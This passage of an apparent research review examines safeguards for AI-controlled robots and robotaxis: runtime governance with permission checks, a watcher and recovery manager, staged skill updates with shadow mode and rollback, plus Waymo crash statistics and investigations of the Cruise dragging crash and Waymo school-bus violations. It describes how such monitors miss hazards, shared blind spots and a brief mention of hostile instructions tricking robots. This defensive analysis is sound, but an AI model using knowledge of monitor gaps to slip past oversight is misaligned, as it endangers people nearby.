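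More importantly, the same strict safeguard lowered the safety cost by 93% for SafeVLA but by only 40% for FLARE. This may be because a safety-trained model already ranks a reasonable alternative second, so removing the unsafe action leaves a good one. Whatever the reason, a safeguard's effect depends on the model, so the two factors in the first section's rough product were not independent here. Training and safeguards together also worked far better than either alone.

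Newer training methods may narrow the gap. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises SafeVLA's approach of adding penalties to rewards, because the model can still break rules or become too cautious. Its method learns from camera images which situations the robot can still recover from. It rewards progress on the task inside that region and recovery near its edge, much like a learned barrier function. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, its safety cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its task success rate was 0.13 higher. Nobody has compared ShieldVLA with SafeDec on the same benchmark.

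Training has the advantage of needing no map of forbidden areas while the robot works. However, learning by trial and error takes a lot of practice and involves unsafe attempts, so *SafeDojo* (2026) has the robot practise inside a model that predicts video of what would happen next. Changing the rules also takes longer with training. If a family has a baby and wants the robot to keep out of the nursery, an engineer can add that rule to SafeDec immediately, while a trained model would need another round of training.

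### Permission first, then a watcher

The safeguards so far act on single movements. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, supervise whole skills, such as grasping an object or driving to another room. They call this runtime governance, and it means that the AI agent can propose actions but cannot command the motors itself:

1. The agent requests a skill and gives the details, for example grasping a glass with a certain force.
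2. An admission check confirms that the skill is registered, suits the current environment and has the necessary permissions.
3. A policy check compares the force, speed and location with written rules. It can allow the request, change it (for example by slowing the arm), refuse it or ask a person.
4. While the skill runs, a runtime monitor that the researchers call the watcher tracks force, speed, location, repeated attempts and people nearby.
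5. If something goes wrong, a recovery manager chooses the response. It may allow a limited number of retries, pause, return to an earlier safe state or hand over to a person.

The team simulated a UR5e robot arm on a mobile base and ran 1,000 random trials for each method. In about half of the trials, the agent tried something it had no permission to do. With no governance, every such attempt went ahead. A fixed set of rules stopped 59.5% of them, and the full system stopped 96.2%. For comparison, the team rebuilt two earlier designs that check only before execution, and these also stopped 96.2%.

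The designs differed in the other half of the trials, where the researchers introduced a problem after the robot had started an approved task, such as too much force, too much speed or a person walking up to it. Robots with only advance checks continued the unsafe action in every case, whereas the full system let it continue in 22.2% of cases. In a separate experiment with failed grasps, blocked paths and similar faults, the robot recovered 33.4% of the time without governance and 90.7% with it. Average recovery time fell from 1.28 to 0.17 seconds.

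Qin and colleagues also removed one part at a time. Without the watcher, unsafe actions continued every time, although recovery from other faults hardly changed. Without the recovery manager, the watcher detected as many problems as before, but successful recoveries fell from 93.0% to 31.1%. Monitoring is therefore of limited use unless the robot can also respond well.

These numbers show how much a watcher of a given quality would help, but not how good a real one would be. The researchers set the watcher's chance of noticing a problem in advance, from 30% in the most relaxed environment to 90% in the strictest, with an average of 60%, so the measured detection rate of 61.3% mostly reflects that choice. The watcher detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it checks for people only when somebody has selected the setting for shared spaces. A home robot should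 always use that setting, but one configuration error could leave the watcher unable to detect people who come too close.

The permission checks take less than a microsecond of computing, and Qin and colleagues expect messages between a real robot's components to add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds. The delay is much longer when a supervisor has to evaluate a request, because a large vision-language model or a person can easily take a second, long enough to more than halve the robot's safe speed. In the simulation, the system blocked every risky request that lacked a person's approval. The approvals were random, however, so the simulation did not test how long people would take to answer or how well they would judge.

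The scheme also assumes that a robot has separate skills with declared limits. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a vision-language-action model isn't divided this way. Governance would then have to restrict the robot's speed and working area, which would make it similar to a movement filter.

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered guardrails because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. In tests with hostile instructions, one such guardrail stopped nearly all the unsafe plans.

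### What false stops cost

The governance system made no false stops in 493 legitimate requests. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a robot that makes 200 requests a day would be stopped wrongly about once a day. Qin and colleagues expect false stops in real use, because the line between permitted and forbidden actions was clear in their simulation but is not in homes.

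This problem is harder for the watcher because it checks continuously. When Qin and colleagues raised its sensitivity from zero to the maximum, the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 79.6% to zero. They say a more sensitive watcher would also raise more false alarms, but they did not count false alarms in this experiment, so maximum sensitivity appears to have no drawback in the results.

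A simple example shows how false alarms could offset a safeguard's benefits. Suppose a watcher checks the scene once a second, raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, and never misses a real danger, which occurs once in 100 hours. Over 100 hours, it makes 360,000 checks and stops the robot unnecessarily 36 times. If one real danger in ten would have injured somebody, the watcher prevents more injuries than it causes only if fewer than one in 360 false stops causes an injury. A robot vacuum would easily pass this test. A robot that often carries hot pans might not, unless its fallback is to put the pan down safely. Owners may also switch off a safeguard that interrupts them every few hours, which these experiments could not test because they included no owners.

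In the SafeDec experiments, every intervention by the strict version followed the rule, yet the robot completed 70 fewer tasks per 1,000. Not completing a task could also be harmful, for example if the robot was supposed to bring somebody their medicine.

### Shared blind spots

AEGIS uses a vision-language model to name the obstacle, and π0.5 was built from a vision-language model, so both may miss the same things, such as a clear glass on a pale table or a black cable on a dark floor. If both miss the glass, the arm moves toward it and the filter does not intervene, because no obstacle has been named. Unlike the failure caused by glare in the earlier example, this one comes from the models' training, so a better camera would not necessarily fix it.

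Some designs tie the safeguard more closely to the model. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides a safety filter with the robot model's own attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of an image the model is using. This makes the filter easy to add, and the attention may well show which objects matter. But the filter may get no warning about objects the model has overlooked, which are the ones it most needs to catch. Training methods can have a similar weakness. ShieldVLA's safety scores come from a vision-language model, and a robot won't learn to avoid a danger that the scores don't penalize.

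A layer that does not interpret the scene, which Reichwein favours, could treat every surface that a depth camera detects as an obstacle. Hu and colleagues explain that this fails for a robot arm because it would also block the object the arm has to pick up. A partial solution is for the model to name only the objects that the arm may touch and for the layer to treat everything else as an obstacle. The arm would then avoid the glass even if the model overlooked it, provided the depth camera could detect it. AEGIS instead protects only the one obstacle that the model names, so a second fragile object beside the carton has no protection.

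Researchers could measure how much blind spots matter by giving the filter the true position of every obstacle from the simulator. The collisions that disappeared would be those caused by perception errors. Replacing the vision-language model with another developer's would then show how many of these collisions were specific to one model. A different kind of checker would have different weaknesses. For example, *From bits to atoms* notes that a text-only guardrail cannot determine whether the robot's body can carry out a movement safely.

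### When an update changes the model

The SafeVLA and FLARE results support the earlier warning that a filter's test results may not carry over to a new model, which may be harder to protect even if it scores higher on every task.

Updates can undo safeguards in other ways too. If a new grasping skill reports its force in different units, the watcher's limit becomes meaningless even though the watcher hasn't changed. An update could also remove the routine that the recovery manager calls to let go of an object and withdraw the arm.

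Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, extend their governance system to updates. They check each new version of a skill for four kinds of compatibility: whether the rest of the system can still call it, whether existing rules still cover everything it can do, whether it behaves acceptably, and whether the recovery routines still work. The new version then goes through these stages:

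1. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with normal tasks, disturbances and attempts to exceed its permissions.
2. It runs in "shadow" mode, receiving the same live inputs as the old version while only the old version controls the robot. The software records where the two differ.
3. If the results are good enough, the new version takes over, perhaps only in low-risk environments at first.
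4. A monitor keeps watching it and restores the old version if its performance or behaviour deteriorates.

The experiment used a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill had six good updates and eight faulty ones, which broke compatibility, requested broader permissions, made the arm move more aggressively or weakened recovery. When every update went live immediately, the arm completed 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the final round. With the staged process, it completed 67.4%, which is 5.5 percentage points lower, and there were no unsafe activations.

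Shadow mode revealed 40% of the harmful changes that the sandbox had missed. But the old version still moves the arm in this mode, so the new version's mistakes have no physical effects. If the new version's grip is too weak, the shadow run records a lower force but no falling glass, so the monitor still matters after the new version takes over. When performance deteriorated after activation, restoring the old version worked in 79.8% of cases.

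These figures are less certain than they look, because the paper's summary describes six rounds of updates with 15 random seeds (separate randomised repeats), while its methods section describes eight rounds with five seeds. The researchers had also planted the faults themselves and knew how to check for them.

Updates to a single large model are harder to check than updates to separate skills, because retraining may change every behaviour at once. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for such a model in which developers validate a new version, then release it, and only then activate it on a robot. A company with thousands of robots could use the time between release and activation to test the new model with the old safeguards, first in shadow mode and then on a few robots.

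## Crash statistics from robotaxis and driver-assistance cars

Crash statistics count injuries on real streets, which simulated safeguard tests cannot do, but they measure only the safety of the car as a whole. Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities. Its published figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the rest of the system. Crash data from cars that a human must supervise help slightly more with this question, because some carmakers monitor the driver far more strictly than others.

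### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its crash rates and updates them as new federal data come out. The figures to June 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash data come from reports that all operators of driverless cars must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with human drivers' crashes on the same kinds of road, leaving out freeways. Peer-reviewed papers by its researchers describe the method, and the latest covers 56.7 million miles.

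| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano quoted the figure in the first row in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). It rests on about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers at the benchmark rate over the same distance. A count of three is very sensitive to chance. Its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The any-injury figure rests on about 183 crashes, and the same calculation gives a narrower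 range of 79% to 85%.

The count of serious crashes is so low that police reports can also affect the result. Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police report does, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers in both cities, but the evidence is stronger for Los Angeles. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance there, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

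Waymo includes deaths in the serious category. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

### How the benchmark drives the result

The reduction depends on two rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's rate ÷ human rate)

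Waymo knows its own crashes and miles almost exactly, but it has to estimate the crash rate for human drivers. It starts with police records and official estimates of how far people drive in each county, then makes two corrections. First, NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Second, its taxis spend more time in dense districts, where people crash more often, so Waymo gives those districts more weight.

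Using data to July 2024, Waymo (2025) reported that the location correction raised human drivers' injury crash rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. Working backwards, the police-reported rate must have been about 2.97 × 0.68 = 2.02. The table compares Waymo's current rate of 0.67 with each of these human rates.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
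| Police-reported crashes only | 2.02 | 67% |
| Plus unreported crashes | 2.97 | 77% |
| Plus the location correction | 3.84 | 83% |

The cars are the same in every row. Both corrections are reasonable, but they account for 16 of the 83 percentage points. The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by city. Waymo does not correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks for unreported crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavorable to its cars. People crash more often late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

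Mistakenly counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles could have a larger effect than either correction. A collision between two human drivers involves two of the vehicles whose miles are in the total, so both must be counted. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would lower the human rate in the first row to about 1.1 and Waymo's reduction to about 40%.

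The reduction in injury rate also depends on the city. Waymo's cars have a higher injury rate in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), but their reduction relative to the human benchmark is larger in San Francisco (90% versus 71%) because the benchmark is much higher there (6.71 versus 1.95). If Waymo moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall reduction would grow even if the cars drove no better.

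### Independent counts and insurance claims

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' institute mentioned earlier, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. To account for unreported crashes, they removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi side rather than adding estimated crashes to the human side. They read the description of each incident and counted it if they thought a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, or if they were unsure.

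Of 736 crashes across all operators, 159 were judged reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%). These judgements were checked against the crash reports, where police involvement appeared in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and 16% of the rest.

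The two approaches' results differ most for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate there at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise it only to 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the institute used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo used the county and gave extra weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, its own figure of 0.67 against the institute's 1.27, its cars would have 47% fewer injury crashes. We can therefore be fairly confident that Waymo's cars crash less, though the exact percentage is much less certain.

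Road speeds could also affect the comparison. About 48% of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the latter. The researchers could not correct for this difference because nobody publishes how far people drive on roads with each speed limit.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, many of which have driver-assistance features, it had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively. This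 implies that recent models had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average car, a much smaller reduction than Waymo's. Liability claims also depend partly on who was to blame, whereas Waymo's own count includes crashes regardless of fault.

### Which crashes remain

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For single-vehicle crashes, the figures are 72 and 2. For front-to-rear crashes, they are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of the human ones, so the shares alone could misleadingly suggest that robotaxis are prone to rear-end collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which studies the mix of crash types, explains that when one type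 falls by more than the total, the other types make up a larger share even if they are rarer too.

Front-to-rear crashes are useful evidence about false stops, because if robotaxis often braked for no reason, other drivers would run into them more than they run into each other. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure rests on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference, but there is no sign in it that needless braking gets the cars hit more often.

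Both counts would leave out some harm from false stops. Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if a Waymo car was in traffic and something touched it. If a taxi stopped needlessly and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash would not count against Waymo. The same rule applies to human drivers, because police databases also leave out cars that were not touched, but a fleet that stopped in odd places would benefit from it more.

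Empty cars also affect the injury figures. In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the institute's study, nobody was in the taxi, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injuries.

### Zoox, Tesla and Baidu

Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's rivals, because calculating a crash rate requires mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 53 reported crashes for Amazon's Zoox and judged 10 of them possibly serious enough to report to the police. For Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, they counted 141 and judged 50 possibly that serious. Neither company's mileage was available in a usable form, and no federal rule requires operators to publish it. Companies with good records have more reason to publish their mileage voluntarily,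 so Waymo's results may not be typical of robotaxis.

Crash counts without mileage can also make a fleet look more dangerous than it is. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company also put far more cars on the road.

Even less evidence is available for Tesla. It opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and it redacted the crash descriptions in the reports it filed that year. In October 2026 the service was still closing at 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said the company was working on not running over pets in the dark. A crash rate for the service would need to be compared with a benchmark that also excludes late-night driving.

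Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis in China, said in late 2025 that its cars had one airbag deployment for roughly every 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. That is about three times Waymo's rate if it counts only airbags in Baidu's own cars, but about half Waymo's rate if it counts airbags in every vehicle in the crash. Comparing Baidu's cars with human drivers would require a benchmark for human drivers on Chinese streets.

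### One score for the whole car

Even Waymo's detailed figures combine everything that contributes to a trip and pool every software version since 2020, so they can't show whether a better model lowered the crash rate. In the institute's data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Those rates are based on only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so the drop could be chance. Changes in where Waymo drove could also have contributed.

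Waymo's crash results also depend on where its cars drive. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts see the cars' use of pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. Waymo's choice of these conditions is itself a safeguard, but the results provide little evidence of how the same model would drive on an unmapped road in winter.

The contribution of remote staff is harder to isolate, because the federal form doesn't distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. In the institute's data, every driverless Cruise crash was coded as having a remote operator or assistant, while the driverless Waymo crashes were coded as having none, although Waymo also uses remote assistance. Waymo credits its remote staff with helping it expand safely. A test of their contribution would have to withdraw them from some cars, and no company would do that on public streets.

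Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet led to a crash. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars drove into construction zones. Waymo reported no collisions from those incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so they would not count towards a crash rate.

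### When the driver is the safeguard

In a Level 2 car, the main safeguard is a human watching the road, and the carmaker has to keep that person attentive. Two ways of monitoring the driver are common. A torque sensor measures the force of a hand on the steering wheel. It is cheap, but it may miss a light grip and can't tell whether the driver is looking at the road. A camera aimed at the driver's face can track the head and eyes, but it can't detect when the driver's mind is wandering.

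If the driver doesn't respond, the car usually shows a visual warning, then sounds an alert, then slows down. Some cars also lock the driver out of the driver-assistance system for the rest of the trip. The lockout matters because drivers can easily ignore a warning that has no consequences.

In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that closed in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and identified 467 in which Autopilot's use was relevant, including 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In more than half of the 109 frontal crashes with enough detail, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. A car at 70 mph covers over 150 metres in that time. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems because Autopilot had weak checks on the driver and drivers could switch it on almost anywhere.

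NHTSA attributed the problem to a mismatch between what Autopilot would do and how little it required of the driver. It did not conclude that Autopilot steered worse than its rivals. A more capable system can make such a mismatch worse, since drivers have less reason to stay alert when it rarely fails. NHTSA compared designs but did not calculate each maker's crash rate per mile, so it could not say how many crashes stricter monitoring would have prevented.

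Drivers also adapt to the checks. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for about a month, covering roughly 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They set off nearly 4,000 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver had a hand on the wheel, but not firmly enough for the sensor to detect it. Over the weeks the drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, so a driver who passes the check may have learned only how it works.

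IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partially automated systems in the same year. It checked whether each system monitors the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly its warnings escalate, and whether it works with the seat belt undone or automatic braking switched off. Eleven scored "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving. Two scored "marginal", and only Lexus's Teammate reached "acceptable". The ratings measure design rather than injuries, and nobody has shown that the better-rated cars crash less.

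In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those that simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, already prevent. One explanation is that steady lane-keeping prevents some crashes while driver inattention causes others, but the data can't separate the two effects.

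Tesla's own statistics look far better, but they are weak evidence of how safe Autopilot is because Tesla makes none of the corrections that Waymo makes. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, about nine times the distance it gives for the average American driver. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while the average includes older cars on every kind of road.

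NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, which also requires driver supervision. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into 2.4 million cars after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another after reports that the system had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019 and assigned the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone.

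The closest thing to a controlled experiment on driver supervision is Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023, which resulted from an NHTSA investigation. The recall's software update targeted supervision rather than steering, with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. Comparing crash rates before and after the update, on the same kinds of road, would give an estimate of the safeguard's effect. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 after 20 crashes in updated cars, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. Those crashes don't show whether the update worked, because that depends on how many miles the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on. Tesla's quarterly averages also don't separate those miles by type of road.

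## Investigations of robotaxi failures

Reconstructing a single failure often lets investigators establish which part went wrong first and whether the other parts limited the harm, which they cannot learn from a crash rate. In most of the cases below, the model misjudged the scene and the safeguards did not catch the mistake. In the worst case, the car dragged an injured woman along the road during its fallback maneuver.

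### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the roadway. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled away with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

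Cruise commissioned two reports on the crash, from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The safety engineer Philip Koopman combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

| Time from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | The woman crosses the taxi's lane. The taxi speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because the model predicts that she will be gone in time |
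| −4.8 s | Her predicted path meets the Nissan's, but the software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 s | The software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
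| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already moving |
| 5.8 s | The software responds to wheel slip and slows the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The first failure was in the model. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It braked about half a second later, after covering 4.4 of the 6.6 metres available to stop, and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. The software was no longer tracking her, and the taxi braked only because the software detected something in the road ahead and treated it as a possible person. This response resembles the layer that Reichwein favours, which does not interpret the scene, but it came too late.

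The fallback then failed a second time. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determined whether the car pulled out of traffic or stayed where it was after a crash, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The subsystem classified this crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that this decision resulted from software errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

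These were common-cause failures. The subsystem diagnosed the impact from the tracking data recorded just before it, and the tracking had already lost the woman, partly because the car's own body blocked its lidar. The model's error therefore carried over to the fallback. Koopman also points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, only has to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over met that definition even though a person was under the car.

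One monitor did help. The woman's body resisted the taxi's movement and made a wheel spin, and the software responded to the slip by slowing the taxi to a stop. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The monitor detected only that the taxi wasn't moving as it should and had no information about a pedestrian.

The taxi waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so remote staff had no chance to intervene. The staff, contractors in Arizona, first received a three-second clip of the collision and then connected to the taxi's live video. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed their permission to move after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably hit. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation.

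After a crash, the better default is for the car to stay stopped, even if a trapped pedestrian is very unlikely. A stopped car can cause another crash, but a needless 30-second stop on a 25 mph street is a nuisance, whereas moving with somebody underneath may kill them.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the collision detection subsystem. The updated version would have kept the car still in this crash. Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, every 10 million to 100 million miles. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a serious-injury crash from any cause about once every 5 million miles. At the worse end of Cruise's estimate, this defect alone could have caused such collisions at about half that rate.

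The remedy did not cover the late braking or the lost tracking. These also mattered because NHTSA was already investigating two Cruise crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, so the system apparently worked as designed, but the design was not good enough for the situation.

Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. The remote contractors saw the car pulling over within seconds, but the company's crisis team had to work out on its own, early the next morning, that the dragging had happened. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The presenters planned to play a video rather than describe the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet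 connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, partly because of this omission. The lawyers reviewed 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors, but they interviewed no regulators, and their review did not cover the safety of the cars.

### Waymo and the school buses

In most American states, drivers coming from either direction on an undivided road must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo on 17 October 2025 after media reports of an incident in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus close to children who were getting off, and driven around it.

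Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the regulator of defects. Waymo's software included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no known problems with stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on to clear the road.

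Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous alone. The feature was sensible for a bus waiting to move, and the new method may have been better on average. Together they caused the car to break the law, which shows that a model update can defeat a rule that nobody has changed. Waymo's validation layer is meant to catch illegal moves, but the recall report does not mention it. If that layer relied on the same prediction, the same error would have made it fail too.

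Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case of a car passing a stopped school bus on 22 September, and in October its engineers noticed that this was happening more often. They installed a fix on the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The company said it knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and that the cars' systems for avoiding people had kept working throughout. Those systems reduce the danger, but a child who runs out from behind a bus may be too close for a car to stop in time, which is why the law requires drivers to wait.

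Waymo's robotaxis kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after the company updated their software. The city's school district wrote to Waymo in November that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo not to drive when children were travelling to and from school, and an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo said it considered its software fixes sufficient and would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reported that the count had reached 24 by mid-January.

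On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a fix worked, and opening one does not mean the fix failed. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

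Both statements can be true. Austin's figures alone do not show that most violations came after the fix, since at most ten of the 24 violations by mid-January came after 5 November. NHTSA must therefore have counted later incidents or incidents elsewhere. The blog Bot Mutiny notes in *Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how the rate changed.

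Waymo's statement is limited evidence of improvement because citations are an incomplete count of violations. Austin had recorded 19 violations by late November, while Waymo knew of only 12 citations related to the defect. Districts can also record violations only where their buses carry cameras, as Austin's do. If citations tracked violations closely, the statement would be strong evidence. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, we would expect about 30 over the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November, and chance could not plausibly explain none.

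Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman (2026) calls Waymo's record "shockingly bad compared to human drivers", based on the data he could find. A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of times each kind of driver encountered a stopped school bus, which is much harder to count than miles driven.

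### How remote assistance works, and a wrong answer

In one Austin case, the car stopped for the bus, and a remote assistance agent then cleared it to proceed. When a Waymo car cannot interpret a scene with enough confidence, its software can send a question to one of these agents. One agent can support many cars because each question takes little time to answer.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for an Austin school bus that was picking up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. The car's software asked an agent in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past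 the bus, whose red lights were flashing and whose stop arms were still out. The question was about the bus's signals, although some news outlets reported that the agent had confirmed that no children were present.

The car safely stopped at first and would probably have stayed there without an answer. The human agent, who was meant to be a safeguard, gave an answer that led it to pass the bus. The agent may have had a poor view or been influenced by the four human drivers who passed the bus before the answer came. A fifth followed the Waymo car. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

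Any system of this kind can be expected to give a wrong answer occasionally. If 3,000 cars each sent agents one question an hour for 15 hours a day, and agents got one answer in 1,000 wrong, 45 of the 45,000 answers each day would be wrong. Most would do no harm, but the software needs some protection against the rest. For example, it could refuse to pass a school bus unless the agent and the car's own cameras both found the signals off. This would cause more false stops, such as behind a parked bus whose lights the cameras had misread.

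### The San Francisco power cut

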